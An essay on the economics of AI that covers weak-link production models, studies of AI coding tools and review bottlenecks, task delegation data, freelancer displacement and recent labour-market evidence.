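Economists call the slowest or scarcest step in a chain of work a weak link. Michael Kremer published the best-known version of the idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones applied it to whole economies in 2011 and more recently to AI. In one version of his model, fully automating a group of tasks multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of spending on those tasks. If they take up a fifth of spending,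 output can rise by no more than 25 per cent, even though the tasks now cost nothing.

Daron Acemoglu asks how savings on individual tasks add up across an economy. If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all work by 30 per cent, the total cost falls by only 3 per cent. This argument for small effects holds even without a bottleneck, as long as AI helps with only a small part of what people do. It therefore weakens as AI spreads to more tasks, whereas a bottleneck can remain until AI reaches the last one.

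### A tenfold rise that adds 26 per cent

A production function is a formula for how much output a firm gets from its inputs. This one combines two inputs:

Y = (aX^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, X is the work that AI helps with, such as writing code, and H is the work that people still do themselves, such as reviewing the code. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on X. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If X and H both start at 1, output also starts at 1.

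An elasticity of 0.25 makes r equal to −3. With equal weights, so that a is 0.5, a tenfold rise in X gives:

Y = (0.5 × 10^−3 + 0.5 × 1^−3)^(−1/3) = 0.5005^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

When X is ten times as large, output rises by about 26 per cent, which is nearly all the gain possible. If X grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and Y becomes 0.5^(−1/3), which is still 1.26 to two decimal places.

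With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = X^0.5 × H^0.5. The same tenfold rise then multiplies output by the square root of ten, an increase of 216 per cent, and there is no upper limit. The table gives the rise in output for several elasticities, with H fixed at 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | X doubles | X rises tenfold | X grows without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
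| 0.50 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1.00 | 41% | 216% | No limit |

The equal weights are only for illustration. With a weight of 0.75 on X, the limit at an elasticity of 0.25 would be 59 per cent instead of 26.

The elasticity matters more as AI improves. When X doubles, output rises by 21 per cent in the first row and 41 per cent in the last, a difference that a researcher could easily miss in noisy data. When X rises tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent in the first row and 216 per cent in the last. Early AI tools made tasks faster by 15 to 50 per cent, so their effects are little help in predicting how much far stronger tools will raise output.

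### From lines of code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers leave a record of every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined GitHub's public records with confidential data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on which AI tools each developer had used.

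The study compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as a programmer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code running on the programmer's computer, edit files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents do a whole task and return a finished change for someone to review.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never did, using the second developer's records from exactly one year earlier. They used older records because many programmers in 2025 who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately. Both developers had proposed a change to a program on the matched date and had been similarly active in the 12 weeks before it. The researchers then measured how far each adopter's output moved from that person's own average before adoption, and compared this with the change in the match's output.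 Their main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

The table shows how much each generation added, as a percentage of what developers had produced before. The last column is the sum of the other three, though rounding can make it differ by one percentage point.

| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
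| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Saved changes (commits) | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Changes proposed for review | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

A commit is a set of related edits that a programmer saves with a short description, and a release is a packaged version that users can install. Together, the three generations of tools raised commits by about 180 per cent, projects by about 50 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release themselves, so they add nothing to the last row. Agents also tend to write wordier code, which may explain some of the steep drop after the first row, but it cannot explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

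The researchers estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps with writing code but not with the later stages. They modelled each stage as a production function that combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. The data fit best with a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output and an elasticity of 0.25. Given a 228 per cent rise in lines of code, these values predict rises of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent at the five later stages. The measured rises were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 per cent.

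If code were free and unlimited and the same values held, releases would still rise by only about 9 per cent. A single stage could pass on a gain of up to 59 per cent, but each later stage shrinks it. Demirer and colleagues call this exercise suggestive because they assumed that all the stages have the same weight and elasticity, and fitted those two numbers to five results.

### How far to trust the 180 per cent

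Programmers often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that contain no AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, was followed by a lasting rise of 23 per cent. Even if busy periods explained a rise of that size among users of supervised agents, most of the 109 per cent rise in their commits would remain. The effect of Claude Code also jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, as we would expect if the AI were responsible. But the study compared users with developers who worked a year earlier, so its estimates could include the effects of other changes in between.

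The figures describe the average developer's percentage gain, which is larger than the gain in total output because less active developers gained more in percentage terms. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55 per cent, but together they produce only 11 per cent more. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217 per cent and the most active quarter gained 62 per cent.

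The estimate for releases is the least certain. It covers only the small minority of developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29 per cent among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. The researchers can't tell whether Claude Code is a better tool or attracted better programmers.

Demirer and colleagues list other limitations. They could judge quality only by how many people downloaded or rated the software. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. And AI is further advanced in programming than in any other field, so the numbers may not apply to law or accounting.

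### More apps, but no more use

After an app is published, people still have to want it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores and tracked how much people used each month's releases over their first three months.

Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps in Google's store for Android phones fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to 60,000. The number of new releases changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

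Total use of the new apps did not rise in any of the three stores run by Apple and Google. Use of phone apps, measured by ratings at Apple and downloads at Google, was roughly flat. Use of browser extensions fell, as it had been doing before agents appeared. A larger share of the new apps had almost no users. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

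The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, because AI has made it worthwhile to publish apps that nobody would have paid a programmer to build. Or they may be just as good but go unnoticed, because attention is as scarce in app stores as elsewhere on the web. The data are consistent with either explanation.

Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that users have gained little. In their view, the flat totals rule out both big new hits and many small successes. They accept that people could have gained by switching to apps that suit them better without using apps more, but they reject this possibility because a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. These conclusions seem too strong for apps that had been on sale for only three months. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that people take time to discover new software and that developers often need several attempts to get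 a product right.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit what developers could spend on AI coding tools, so it was an unusually favourable place for AI to succeed.

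The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 44.3 changes a month in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Little changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although part of this difference may be because productive people choose to use AI more.

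He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both developers who used the tools and those who didn't. Better models and automated reviewers may have caused some of it, so AI's total contribution is between 1.5 times and the full 2.09. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and two stricter statistical methods gave individual gains of only 14 to 18 per cent, which could be due to chance.

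Developers may be tempted to meet a public target without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into two. This was probably not the main cause of the gain, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 and the number of new features and repairs per developer at least doubled. Developers also worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The strain fell on the people who review changes before the company accepts them. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were proposing them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled. The company coped mainly by passing reviews to machines:

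| | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

About half of all changes went through with a person's approval but no comment, both before and after. Programmers did not later undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These crude measures of quality would miss a security flaw or code that nobody understands a year later.

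Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That comes to about $19 for each proposed change, and less than a tenth of a typical American software engineer's pay. Even a 14 per cent gain would justify this spending if the extra changes were worth as much as the old ones. But He and colleagues had no data on what the added code achieved or whether customers paid for it.

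### What executives and industry figures show

Most firms have yet to notice any gain from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said that it had had no effect on employment or on productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years.

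Some of these firms may have had small gains that their executives didn't notice, because a gain of 1 per cent is hard to notice among everything else that moves sales. Many firms were also using AI very little. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Most of the three years they were asked about came before companies had agents.

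The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent, output by 0.8 per cent and employment falling by 0.7 per cent. On those figures, nearly half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, at 2.25 per cent, which is less than 1 per cent a year.

Output per worker is already rising much faster in some American industries. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports calculations by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research for the three industries that use AI most: information, professional services and finance. Their output per worker has grown by about 5 per cent a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2 per cent a year between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy, annual growth rose from 0.9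 to 1.4 per cent.

The three industries produce about a quarter of private output. If AI caused their entire acceleration of 2.8 percentage points, it would have added about 0.7 points a year to productivity growth in the private economy. That would be large by historical standards, but AI probably caused only part of the acceleration. The acceleration began in 2022, before most firms had any generative AI, and it hardly appears in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by Human Resources Director.

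Falling employment has also raised the productivity figures. Output in the information industry, which includes software and telecoms, rose by 35 per cent between late 2022 and mid-2026 while employment fell by 10 per cent, so output per job rose by half. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and some may have been cutting staff they didn't need. Goldman Sachs economists found in October 2026 that American industries outside manufacturing had weaker employment growth if they relied more on AI, but the correlation doesn't show that AI was the cause.

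AI has not raised most firms' profits either, despite higher output per worker. In *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside the largest technology companies.

### National productivity

American output per hour, excluding farms and government, was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent during that quarter, the fastest since 2020. However, a single quarter is a poor guide, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 per cent.

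Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. The current period also includes three years before ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They did most of their analysis by June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

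AI can greatly help individual programmers and still have only a small effect on national output. *Who is using AI to code* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States, and calculates that this raised the quarterly output of code by only 3.6 per cent. Because programmers are a small part of the workforce, the effect on national output would be smaller still.

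### Whether the bottlenecks will ease

The main reply to the weak-link argument is that weak links change, because AI can take over later stages of the work and firms can reorganise around the stages that remain slow. The production function shows how much this could matter. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, doubling the human input H at the start raises output by 21 per cent. Once X has risen tenfold, doubling H nearly doubles output, from 1.26 to 2.51. Faster review is therefore far more valuable when code is abundant, which gives firms a strong reason to look for it.

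Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between gains on tasks and gains in finished software to narrow as tools reach later stages of the work, and there are signs of this. Their model, fitted to autocomplete, predicts that releases would rise by about 9 per cent if supervised agents helped only with writing code. The measured rise was 20 per cent, which is consistent with these agents also helping programmers to assemble and describe their changes. Autonomous agents raised the number of changes proposed for review twice as much as they raised the number of commits, because they prepare the proposals themselves.

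Reorganisation usually takes longer. The standard precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computers in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

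Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He and colleagues cite research showing that large investments in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked, taught employees new skills and let more of them make decisions.

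At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in collections of code started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Newer code also uses more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. A firm with a lot of old software may have to rebuild much of it before it gets the larger gain, as factory owners had to rebuild their workshops.

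Firms may adapt to AI faster than they did to electricity, because changing a review process doesn't require a new building. At the same company, automated reviews overtook human ones within months. But when a firm checks less carefully to remove a bottleneck, the careful checks may still be needed. If the AI reviewers are good enough, the gain will last. If they miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, the company will have more failures and repairs later, and its count of merged changes will have overstated the gain.

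Other weak links lie outside the firm. A software company can speed up its own reviews, but it can't give customers more time to try new apps, and it can't make a hospital approve new software sooner. Better recommendations might help people find good apps among the many new ones, and the apps may improve as developers respond to their first users. The app store data run only to early 2026, about a year after supervised agents came into wide use, so use of the new apps could still rise slowly.

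## Which tasks are handed to AI, and when that reduces the demand for workers

When AI helps staff get more done, their employer can produce more with the same people, or the same amount with fewer. The choice depends partly on which tasks AI takes over and how much more customers buy when the price falls.

### What people delegate

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish data on how people use their models, but they classify the uses differently. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or asks for something like an email and then only for changes to it. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user develops a piece of work together with Claude, asks it to check something, or asks for an explanation.

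Anthropic's January 2026 report gives these shares for its chat service, as percentages of all conversations:

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augmentation | 56 | 47 | 52 |
| Automation | 41 | 49 | 45 |
| Whole tasks handed over (part of automation) | 27 | 39 | 32 |

Delegation in chat rose quickly and then fell back, and augmentation's share rose slightly again by February 2026. But the chat figures miss some delegation, because programmers were moving their work from chat to more automated tools. Businesses that build Claude into their own software also delegate more. In 2025, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of that use as automation, although the share had dropped sharply by February 2026.

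How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. Anthropic's June 2026 report compares chat with Claude Code, its agent. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so took one human prompt. Claude made more of the decisions in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two thirds of the overall gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks, and the gap remained among sessions that used the same model. A worker who switches from chat to an agent may therefore hand over much more even if the job and the model's abilities stay the same.

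OpenAI's *Signals individual data* divides messages to ChatGPT into asking (wanting information), doing (wanting a finished output) and expressing (sharing a view or feeling). In 2025, 49 per cent of messages were asking and 40 per cent were doing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Among messages about work, 56 per cent were doing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* reported in August 2026 that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. "Doing" is broader than Anthropic's category of automation, since it includes asking for a draft and then spending an hour rewriting it with ChatGPT's help.

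People are giving larger jobs to Codex, OpenAI's agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17.3 per cent of users with business accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but that it produced 63.3 per cent of the output tokens on those accounts. Agents use so many tokens that this figure exaggerates the change, and the size of the jobs is a better measure. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of Codex users with individual accounts gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. An AI classifier estimated those times from the wording of the requests.

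These categories don't show whether anyone lost work. If the baker spends 13 rounds with Claude on a blog post about sourdough, Anthropic counts it as augmentation, even if she would otherwise have paid a writer. If Claude translates her menu, that counts as automation, even if she would never have paid a translator. The person who loses work is often someone other than the user. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports that 43.5 per cent of messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned work from an occupation other than the user's, as when a salesperson explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst.

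### What firms stopped buying from freelancers

Direct replacement is easiest to see on freelance platforms, where clients buy single pieces of work and can stop without dismissing anyone. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of ChatGPT conversations but 1.3 per cent of Upwork postings. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. The share of postings for video and animation, which people seldom do in ChatGPT, had risen by about a third by late 2025.

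If AI simply replaced freelancers, kinds of work that make up a larger share of ChatGPT use than of Upwork postings would lose share on Upwork, and the others would gain it. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted this pattern. Another 14 lost share even though ChatGPT use was relatively low, and six gained share even though it was relatively high. In the year to early 2026, web development lost the most share and mobile development gained the most. AI's skill at programming can't by itself explain both changes. A gain in share also doesn't necessarily mean that demand grew, because postings on Upwork fell overall. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if clients keep hiring freelancers who use AI.

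*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's payment records to follow firms that had paid freelance platforms in early 2022, before ChatGPT. The platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that had paid the platforms in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later.

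Some of those firms would have stopped anyway once a project ended, and a sample of only firms that were already buying is more likely to show a later fall in spending. Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them little. For every dollar they cut from freelance platforms, the most reliant group spent 3 cents more on AI, and the next group spent 30 cents more. These figures leave out the pay of any employee who now instructs the model and checks its output, as well as AI bought from Google or Microsoft, so they don't measure the full cost of doing the same work with AI. The records also don't show whether the firms still got the same work done. The comparison is weakened further because the most reliant firms were spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021.

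*Payrolls to Prompts* cites research that found demand fell by 20 to 50 per cent for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that the sharpest falls were in short jobs. It also reports that in complementary fields, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled workers but fell for novices. In the occupations most exposed to AI, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026).

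AI will probably affect employees less than it has affected freelancers. Chin and colleagues cite a model by Garicano, Li and Wu in which the effect of AI depends on how easily a task can be separated from the rest of a job. A client who hires a freelancer to write a product description has already separated that task. An employee who writes product descriptions may also know the products, deal with the photographer and answer customers' complaints, so a firm can't easily give only the writing to AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that the heaviest spenders on AI among 21,559 American firms increased employment by about 10 per cent after adopting it.

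### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard model for adding up these losses and gains. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. New technology affects the demand for labour in three ways.

When the mixer takes over kneading, the baker needs fewer hours of help for each loaf, which is called the displacement effect. Her bread also becomes cheaper to make, so she can lower the price. If she then sells more, she may need more help with shaping and serving. Customers who save money on bread may also spend it on something else that people produce. These two sources of demand for workers make up the productivity effect. The technology may also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as maintaining the mixer or designing cakes that nobody had time to make before.

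In this model, the worst technology for workers is one that does their tasks only slightly more cheaply than they do. It displaces as many hours as a much cheaper one would, but barely lowers the price of the product, so demand rises too little to make up for the lost work. An AI system that takes over most of a job but has high fees could have this effect.

Some new tasks have already appeared. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees who build tools to track their AI agents and monitor what the agents produce. On Upwork, clients ask freelancers to connect AI models to their software and to produce AI-generated video. Postings that involve AI have fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than others in the same category and month, according to Chin and colleagues. But the new work may not go to the people who lost work to AI, because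 a writer who has lost commissions for product descriptions may not be able to connect a model to a company's database.

### Whether AI takes the routine part or the expert part

Two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks to AI with opposite effects on their workers. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect depends on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than the tasks given to AI.

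If a machine takes over the routine part of a job, fewer people are qualified to do the difficult part that remains, so wages tend to rise while employment falls. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the rest, so wages tend to fall while employment grows. People already in an occupation can therefore be worse off even when employment in it rises. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data.

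In its January 2026 report, Anthropic calculated what would remain of each occupation without the tasks for which people already use Claude. Travel agents would no longer plan complicated trips but would still sell tickets and collect payments. Property managers would no longer do bookkeeping but would still negotiate contracts and deal with owners and tenants. By Autor and Thompson's argument, travel agents' pay would fall and property managers' pay would rise. However, the calculation removes the whole of any task for which people use Claude, even if they still do much of it themselves.

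AI agents may already be making knowledge of particular programming languages less scarce. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* followed 5,346 programmers who started using Claude Code. Before adopting it, they used an average of 0.9 languages a month, and in the month they adopted it they used 2.5 more. They can now deliver software in a language they could not write unaided, as long as they can specify what they want and check the result. Some may have adopted Claude Code because they were about to start work in an unfamiliar language, so the agent may not have caused the whole increase. To the extent that it did, specialists in those languages face more competition, and a programmer's general judgment is worth more.

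Economists often measure an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that a language model can do or speed up. Exposure alone doesn't distinguish the travel agent from the property manager. It also doesn't measure how much more of the service people would buy if the price fell.

### When ten hours of work become six

Suppose a service takes ten hours of labour and AI cuts this to six. If the price falls in line with the cost, customers pay 0.6 of the old price. If their elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price, they buy 0.6^(−e) times as much as before. Multiplying the hours per service by the number of services gives the new demand for labour, as a share of the old:

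labour = 0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1−e)

The first 0.6 is the displacement effect, and 0.6^(−e) is the productivity effect within this one market. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 29 per cent more, but labour demand still falls by 23 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out. At 1.5, sales more than double and labour demand rises by 29 per cent.

The example so far assumes that the AI is free. If its fee for each service equals one hour's pay, each service costs seven hours' pay instead of six, and the price falls only to 0.7 of its old level. Labour demand becomes 0.6 × 0.7^(−e) of its old level, so it rises only if e is greater than log 0.6 / log 0.7, or about 1.43.

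| Elasticity of demand | Labour demand with free AI | Labour demand when the fee equals one hour's pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −23% | −28% |
| 1.0 | No change | −14% |
| 1.5 | +29% | +2% |
| 2.0 | +67% | +22% |

In the row for an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. All of that money still goes to workers if AI is free, but with the fee, a seventh of it goes to the AI company, so working hours fall by a seventh. Cheaper tokens bring the threshold back towards 1, while agents that use more tokens push it up.

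The example also assumes that the seller passes on the whole saving. If the AI is free but the seller keeps half the saving as profit, the price falls to 0.8 and the elasticity has to exceed about 2.3 before labour demand rises. Competition makes it less likely that freelancers can keep the saving. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, suggests that once clients and workers use the same tools, the price is based on the shorter working time. The lower price helps total employment if demand is elastic, but an individual freelancer may have to complete many more jobs to earn the same income.

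### Will cheap thinking create more work?

Casado and Wang predict that generative AI will create jobs because of the Jevons paradox, which they limit to goods with elastic demand. In *The Cognitive Revolution*, Sequoia Capital predicts almost unlimited demand for cheap thinking because most problems currently get little thought. For example, a radiologist spends minutes on a scan, and a small business can't afford a financial analyst. Casado and Wang's firm, like Sequoia, invests in technology companies, and neither firm offers a measured elasticity for any kind of mental work. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, was more careful in June 2026, saying that people might buy more of something when its price falls "if demand is elastic", according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

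Jevons was writing about coal, whose closest equivalent in AI is computing. More efficient steam engines could increase the use of coal while reducing the number of people who pumped water or spun thread by hand. We can therefore infer little about labour from the rise in spending on tokens.

Sequoia's own account of history includes farming, where cheaper production did not create jobs in the same industry. More than 75 per cent of American workers farmed in 1800, and about 1 per cent do today. Food became much cheaper to produce, but people can eat only so much. Former farm workers and their children found jobs in other industries, some of which did not exist in 1800. This is a good reason to expect new work somewhere in the economy, though not necessarily in the occupation that AI makes more productive.

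The move to other work can also take a long time. Sequoia cites a period that the economic historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Many of the handloom weavers who lost their trade in the first period died before the second began.

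Demand is probably inelastic for work that customers need in a fixed amount. A household files one tax return a year, whatever the accountant charges. The same applies to annual audits and to many contracts. Demand is more likely to be elastic where people now go without a service because of its price, as with Sequoia's small business. Demand for custom software may also be elastic, since many firms have tasks that would be worth automating if a program cost a tenth as much.

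Consumer software looks less promising. The number of new iPhone apps roughly doubled, but Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps did not increase. Apps were often already free, so this isn't an estimate of elasticity, but it suggests that time limits how much more software people want. Demand can also become less elastic as prices fall. Clothing sales grew enormously when machines made cloth cheap, but people who already own plenty of clothes have less use for more.

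Even when demand is highly elastic, AI may do most of the extra work. Suppose AI improves until the ten-hour service takes only half an hour of human time, while the AI fee still equals one hour's pay. The total cost falls from ten hours' pay to one and a half. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 17 times as much, but people work 14 per cent fewer hours in total than before AI. Two thirds of customers' spending on the service then goes to the AI company.

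Demand for freelance writers has already fallen, even though people produce a great deal of text with ChatGPT, probably far more than they ever commissioned. Sequoia expects machines to do 99.9 per cent of cognitive work in the near future, compared with 1 per cent a century ago, and says that people will not think less as a result. With those shares, the total amount of cognitive work would have to grow to about 990 times what it was a century ago for the amount people do to stay the same.

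Anthropic is an early example of a firm in which most of the added hours are machine hours. By August 2026, its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Output per person rose, and junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the jobs it was hiring for. Even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. More agents will mean more work for people if somebody has to read that output, but this extra work will disappear if better models make most of the reading unnecessary. Few other companies have such easy access to AI or such fast-growing sales, so the same ratio of agent hours to employee hours could affect hiring differently elsewhere.

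Pay could fall even in a growing economy. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the United States in 2030. If AI raises growth to about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise, depending on the industry. In scenarios where growth is faster than ever before, society is far richer, but knowledge workers have lower wages and worse job prospects.

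People will keep more of the extra work where customers want a human involved or the law requires one. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that AI replaces labour most easily where output is standardised and cheap to review and buyers accept work that is good enough. They expect it to replace less labour where errors are costly or someone has to take responsibility. If cheap drafting doubles the number of building designs and a licensed engineer must approve each one, engineers will have twice as many designs to approve. How many more engineers are needed depends on how long each approval takes.

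## What employment and wage records show

Cheaper cognitive work could raise or lower demand for workers, so economists have searched payroll records, job advertisements and household surveys to see which is happening. They have traced few layoffs to AI and found little effect on total employment. But several studies find that employers are hiring fewer beginners in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists still dispute how much of that decline AI caused.

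### Slow hiring and few layoffs

In late 2026, layoffs in the United States were low, but people looking for work struggled to find it. Forecasters expected an unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent for November, low by historical standards, according to Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026). Yet more than a quarter of the unemployed had been searching for at least six months, the largest share since 2021. New claims for unemployment benefit stayed below 200,000 a week for two consecutive weeks in September. Berger (2026) concluded from this in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that layoffs were very low.

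Unemployment depends on how many people lose jobs and how quickly the unemployed find new ones. If 1 per cent of workers become unemployed each month and 25 per cent of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at 1/(1 + 25), or 3.8 per cent. If only 20 per cent find work each month, it settles at 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8 per cent, even though workers lose jobs at the same rate.

The pattern is similar in the United States. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to people staying unemployed longer. Job-finding rates fell more in occupations highly exposed to AI. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations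 were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster.

AI can explain only part of this slowdown. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculate that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI is tiny compared with ordinary turnover. One widely shared report counted 55,000 in the United States in 2025. American employers regularly lay off more than 1.5 million people in a single month, according to *The Tinder-ization of the job market* (Darling, 2026).

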